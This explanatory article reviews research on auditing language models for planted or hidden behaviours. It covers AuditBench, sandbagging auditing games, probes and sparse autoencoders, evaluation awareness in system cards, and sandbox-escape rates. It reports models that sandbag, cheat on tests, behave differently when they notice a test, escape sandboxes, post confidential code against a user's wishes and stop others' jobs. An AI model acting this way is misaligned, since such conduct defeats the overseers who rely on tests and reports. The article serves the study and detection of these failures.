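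More attempts would narrow that range, but people can't audit a model again once they know the answer. Later studies therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents, which start each audit with no memory of earlier ones.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare auditing tools on many models. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in most conversations, while others are narrow, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic employees.

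The researchers used two methods to train each of the 14 behaviours into copies of the model. They trained some copies on 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the resulting models revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers used two further methods to train them not to. One used rewritten replies with the admission removed, and the other also used the original admissions as examples of what to avoid. Applying every combination of methods to each behaviour produced 56 models.

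The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten predictions, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Each tool had 16 runs on each of the 56 models, or 896 runs per tool.

| tool added to ordinary chat | runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
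| none | 35.5% |
| text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The three best tools make the target write outside its usual role as an assistant. In text completion, the target continues a raw document instead of answering a user. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the target's reply. A model that has learned not to disclose a behaviour as an assistant may still reveal it in these settings. The helper model is useful because it writes many varied prompts at once. Without it, the agent never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

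The five white-box tools were two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens (which translates activations in a middle layer into likely next words) and activation oracles. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. How much these tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

| behaviour planted with | trained not to confess with | effect of adding a white-box tool (average of five) |
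|---|---|---|
| documents | rewritten replies | success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| transcripts | rewritten replies | about 34% with or without |
| documents | rewritten replies and bad examples | success fell by 3.5 points |
| transcripts | rewritten replies and bad examples | success fell by 3.8 points |

The models in the last row were the hardest to audit. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on them. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which row most resembles a fault that arises by accident in a commercial model.

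Extra information can make an auditor less effective. Steering towards honesty often made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent then pursued false leads. In other cases the tool gave good evidence that the agent failed to use. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sellam and colleagues had the same difficulty in 2018, when they could inspect every activation but had no hypothesis to test.

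Sparse autoencoder features helped the auditing agent detect one model's scepticism of AI regulation. Using chat alone, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, it saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about specific laws, and succeeded in 8 of 16. Activation oracles raised this to 14. However, text completion and prefilling with a helper each reached 15 without using the model's internals.

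These results are bad for white-box tools, but a more capable agent might make better use of noisy evidence. The scoring was also generous, because in a real audit nobody knows which of the ten predictions is right, so someone would have to test them all. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor would report one in a model that has none.

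### Models that hide what they can do

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Sandbagging matters because developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide what safeguards a model needs. For this study, the UK AI Security Institute included models that did not sandbag in an exercise with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic.

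A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning that they underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. Each of these two had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test with the password, which proved that it had an ability it didn't show otherwise. The other three could have odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people then had to identify the sandbagging models.

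| phase | time | methods | models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 person-hours | reading transcripts, prompting, deception probes | 1 of 5 |
| 2 | 80 person-hours | the models could also be trained further | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the blue team accused all three healthy models and missed one of the two sandbaggers, so it judged only one of the five models correctly. Accusing all five without examining them would have been right about two. Reading transcripts failed mainly because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural.

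The only internal method the blue team used during the game was deception probes, which were linear probes fitted to examples of honest and deceptive text. The probes correctly identified one sandbagging model on many of the tests, which black-box methods did not. But they also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives, and the blue team struggled to judge what a normal reading looked like. Sparse autoencoders showed some promise after the game, when the researchers already knew the answers.

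When sandbagging is rare, most of the models a probe flags can be healthy. Suppose 5% of models sandbag, and a probe flags 90% of them but also 20% of healthy models. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 45 sandbaggers and 190 healthy models, so only about one in five flagged models would be sandbagging.

The most effective method was to train each model on a single correct answer to a test question. This restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove any sandbagging before they measure a model's abilities, whether or not they have detected it. Anyone using this method must be allowed to change the weights but doesn't need to understand them.

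The game involved one blue team and one base model. The red team also trained directly for underperformance, and Taylor and colleagues warn that a password lock may be easier to undo than sandbagging that a model develops by itself.

### Why the planting method matters

Most of these exercises plant a behaviour in a finished model through a short extra round of training, which tends to leave conspicuous traces. Researchers have found that the average difference in activations between the trained model and the original, even on unrelated text, can be enough to reveal what the extra training was about. If accidental faults leave no such traces, tests with planted faults make inspection look easier than it is.

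Szablewski and colleagues tested this with 61 models of about a billion parameters, built from two open models. They planted three harmless habits: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a tendency to mention submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods for each habit and adjusted the training so that nearly all versions showed it about equally often. If a white-box tool found the habit more easily in some versions, it was therefore unlikely to be because those versions showed it more often.

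They also made 96 models that learned a habit only by copying the answers of another model that already had it. The table gives the share of attempts in which an investigator using an activation oracle identified the habit.

| how the model acquired the habit | identified |
|---|---|
| direct training, average | 41.1% |
| direct training, with the habit mixed into the original developer's training data | 10.8% |
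| copying another model, average | 16.3% |
| copying a model that had learned from pairs of better and worse answers | 5.6% |

The second row is closest to how a fault might arise during ordinary development, and its success rate is about a quarter of the average. A copied habit may be hard to detect because the student is trained only on another model's normal answers, not on the artificial texts that first taught that model the habit. But no training method was consistently the hardest to detect across habits, tools and base models. Mixing an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

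These results also give some support to white-box tools. An investigator reading samples of the models' ordinary output almost never identified the habit, and Szablewski and colleagues excluded the few models where this was easy. The oracle could sometimes identify a habit from activations on unrelated text. In AuditBench the agent could ask any question, which may be why black-box tools did much better there.

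The strongest results in this study, however, came from comparing a model with its version from before the extra training. Without that comparison, the tools often performed poorly, and sparse autoencoders gave little usable information even with it. A developer usually has earlier versions of its own models, but an outside auditor may not. The study used small models with harmless habits, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a model such as Claude.

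### Models that recognise tests

Developers publish a system card, a document that reports their tests, with each major model. Since 2025 Anthropic has used these cards to describe what its researchers found inside Claude. Much of this work concerns evaluation awareness, in which a model detects that it is being tested. Internal evidence is especially useful here because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every behavioural test and still be unsafe.

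The white-box investigations section of Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers changes during training and experiments on two kinds of test. In one, researchers tempted the model to misbehave, and in the other, they ran longer auditing conversations. Hua notes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that features related to evaluation became active more often as training went on. For example, they were active on a series of emails designed to trick the model into blackmail, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*.

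When the researchers then suppressed these features by steering, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Anthropic concluded that recognising a test affects some of the model's behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it. But Transformer reports that Sonnet 4.5 still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models with these features suppressed.

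Anthropic did a similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, and thezvi's post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes its account. Suppression modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator, and had little effect on other tests. Anthropic suggests that the model may behave better when it thinks somebody is watching, in which case it would be more willing to help with misuse in real use than the tests suggest. Another explanation Anthropic offers is that noticing that a request looks artificial may be part of how the model recognises misuse, and would work just as well outside a test. Thezvi thinks it should be possible to find out which explanation is right.

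One way to distinguish the two explanations might be to suppress the same features on real requests, some harmful and some harmless. If the first explanation is right, suppression should make little difference, since the model doesn't think it is in a test. If the second is right, the model should help more often with the harmful requests. Either result would still need a comparison with steering in unrelated directions, because AuditBench showed that steering can produce misleading answers. The original suppression may also have been incomplete, since by some measures it did little to reduce the model's unexpressed awareness of being tested.

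Later cards report that awareness of being tested is widespread but has limited effects. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. These findings are separate because a model can represent a difference without acting on it.

### Scoring awareness from the inside

By November 2026, when it released Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic was scoring whole sets of audit transcripts from internal evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a particular choice it made.

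The share of transcripts with such a score was 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and higher for each of the three models in the table. The last column, from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), gives results from over 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment for running programs. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping the sandbox.

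| model | audit transcripts where awareness shaped a choice | sandbox scenarios where the model used files or credentials from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

Between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, escapes fell by a factor of about six while awareness of being tested hardly changed. This is some reason to doubt that the newer models escape less often because they are better at noticing tests. But escapes and awareness were measured in different tests, and awareness may have changed more in the sandbox than in the audit transcripts.

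Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic barely estimates how much, or in which direction, awareness of being tested changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. If awareness shapes a choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, a reader needs to know whether it made those choices better or worse. An audit would be too reassuring if the model refused a harmful request because it suspected a test, and too alarming if it took a risk because it thought nothing was real. The percentage doesn't distinguish between these cases. Cheema also finds the card's wording unclear about how common awareness is. Anthropic says that the model's frequent suspicion of tests makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

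*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the automated evaluators of that model came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It also argues that the card underestimates evaluation awareness.

### What features add to an account of bad behaviour

Internal evidence can also help explain misbehaviour researchers have already seen. During testing, Claude Mythos Preview once posted confidential code publicly against its user's wishes. In another case, it was asked to stop one evaluation job but stopped everyone's jobs. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, part of an online summary of the system card, Anthropic had trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, and used gradients to find which features had influenced its actions. *Section 4a* of that summary reports that features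 for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during such episodes.

The summary's conclusion that the model knew its actions were deceptive goes further than the features alone can justify. A feature labelled "avoiding suspicion" might represent the model's own plan or respond to secrecy in the material the model was handling. To tell these apart, researchers could check whether the feature stays inactive when the model handles similar material without doing anything wrong, and whether removing it at its natural strength changes what the model does. Anthropic's own conclusion about motives was milder. It was "fairly confident" that the model was trying to complete its users' tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goals of its own.

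Anthropic reports that its analyses indicate the later Mythos 5 is aware that some of its reckless or destructive actions are transgressive as it carries them out. If so, better instructions about what is forbidden may not be enough to prevent such actions.

Features can also help researchers decide which transcripts to read. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts and checked them for features linked to cheating, deception, evaluation awareness and distress (*Section 4b*). A false alarm does little harm here, because a person or another model can read the flagged transcript.

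Internal inspection does not seem to have decided Anthropic's overall judgement of risk. In 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributes the change to incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low".

Other developers may publish less. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi calls OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" after reading Anthropic's cards for Mythos and Opus 4.7. He is criticizing the card in general, not just its coverage of inspection. A short card doesn't prove that a company did little inspection, but outsiders can't assess unpublished work.

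### What an outside auditor can open

Anthropic's internal findings come from its own researchers, and an outsider would need much more than a customer's access to check them. Besides access to weights, activations and gradients, auditors may also want what researchers call outside-the-box access, meaning the training data, code, documents and internal test results. In AuditBench, someone who could search the training data of the document-trained models would find thousands of texts describing the planted behaviour, and would hardly need to examine the model.

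Some kinds of access short of white-box are also useful. Prefilling and text completion count as black-box tools because they don't reveal activations, but an ordinary chat window offers neither. A developer could provide both, and perhaps further training, through a special interface without sharing any weights. Results from AuditBench and the sandbagging game suggest that this access would help an auditor more than a large file of activations.

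Developers refuse deeper access for two main reasons. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its safeguards, and the training methods and data are trade secrets. To reduce both risks, the developer can run the auditor's tools on its own computers and return only the results, or let auditors work in a secure room on its premises. Contracts can also impose confidentiality, as they do for financial auditors. If the developer runs the tools, auditors also need some way to verify that it used the right model.

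Current outside evaluations can be much narrower. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, using five tasks and 10 business days of API access. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and says its summary doesn't assess whether the model has particular alignment properties. The agreement was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. The evaluation provides useful evidence about what the model can do, but it doesn't check Anthropic's claims about the model's internal states.

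The EU's AI Act may give auditors more access to model internals. It allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. These powers have been in force since August 2026. The Act doesn't specify which white-box tools an evaluator may use, so much depends on what the Commission requests. In September 2026, laboratories also pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company. How much this helps internal inspection depends on whether these evaluators can record activations, compare a model with its earlier versions and publish their findings without the company's approval.

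### The model and the product

An inspector with complete access to a model's weights would still see only part of the system people use. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The inspector would find no difference between their weights, but Fable blocks requests to write exploits for security flaws, while approved organisations can make such requests to Mythos.

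When Fable blocks a request about cybersecurity, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Opus 5 answers blocked requests about biology. An auditor would learn nothing about those answers from inspecting Fable's weights. The filters also change separately from the model's abilities. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are just as robust. To check that claim, an auditor would have to test the filters, which are also trained models and can have their own faults.

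A model's behavior also depends on its instructions. The AuditBench models trained on documents learned about a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and the researchers told them they were PRISM-4 in a system prompt, a hidden instruction at the start of each conversation. Inspecting the weights might reveal what a model has learned about PRISM-4, but the weights don't contain the prompt an operator will write.

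Tools add further risks. For example, a model that controls a computer can delete files, which it couldn't do if it could only write text. To limit such risks, Anthropic has added a classifier that checks coding agents' actions before they run, as Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports. Anthropic also tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its production safeguards, and found that it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Because this test left out the safeguards, a tester who wants to know how often the product would carry out malicious requests has to run it with the same prompts, tools and filters that its users will have.
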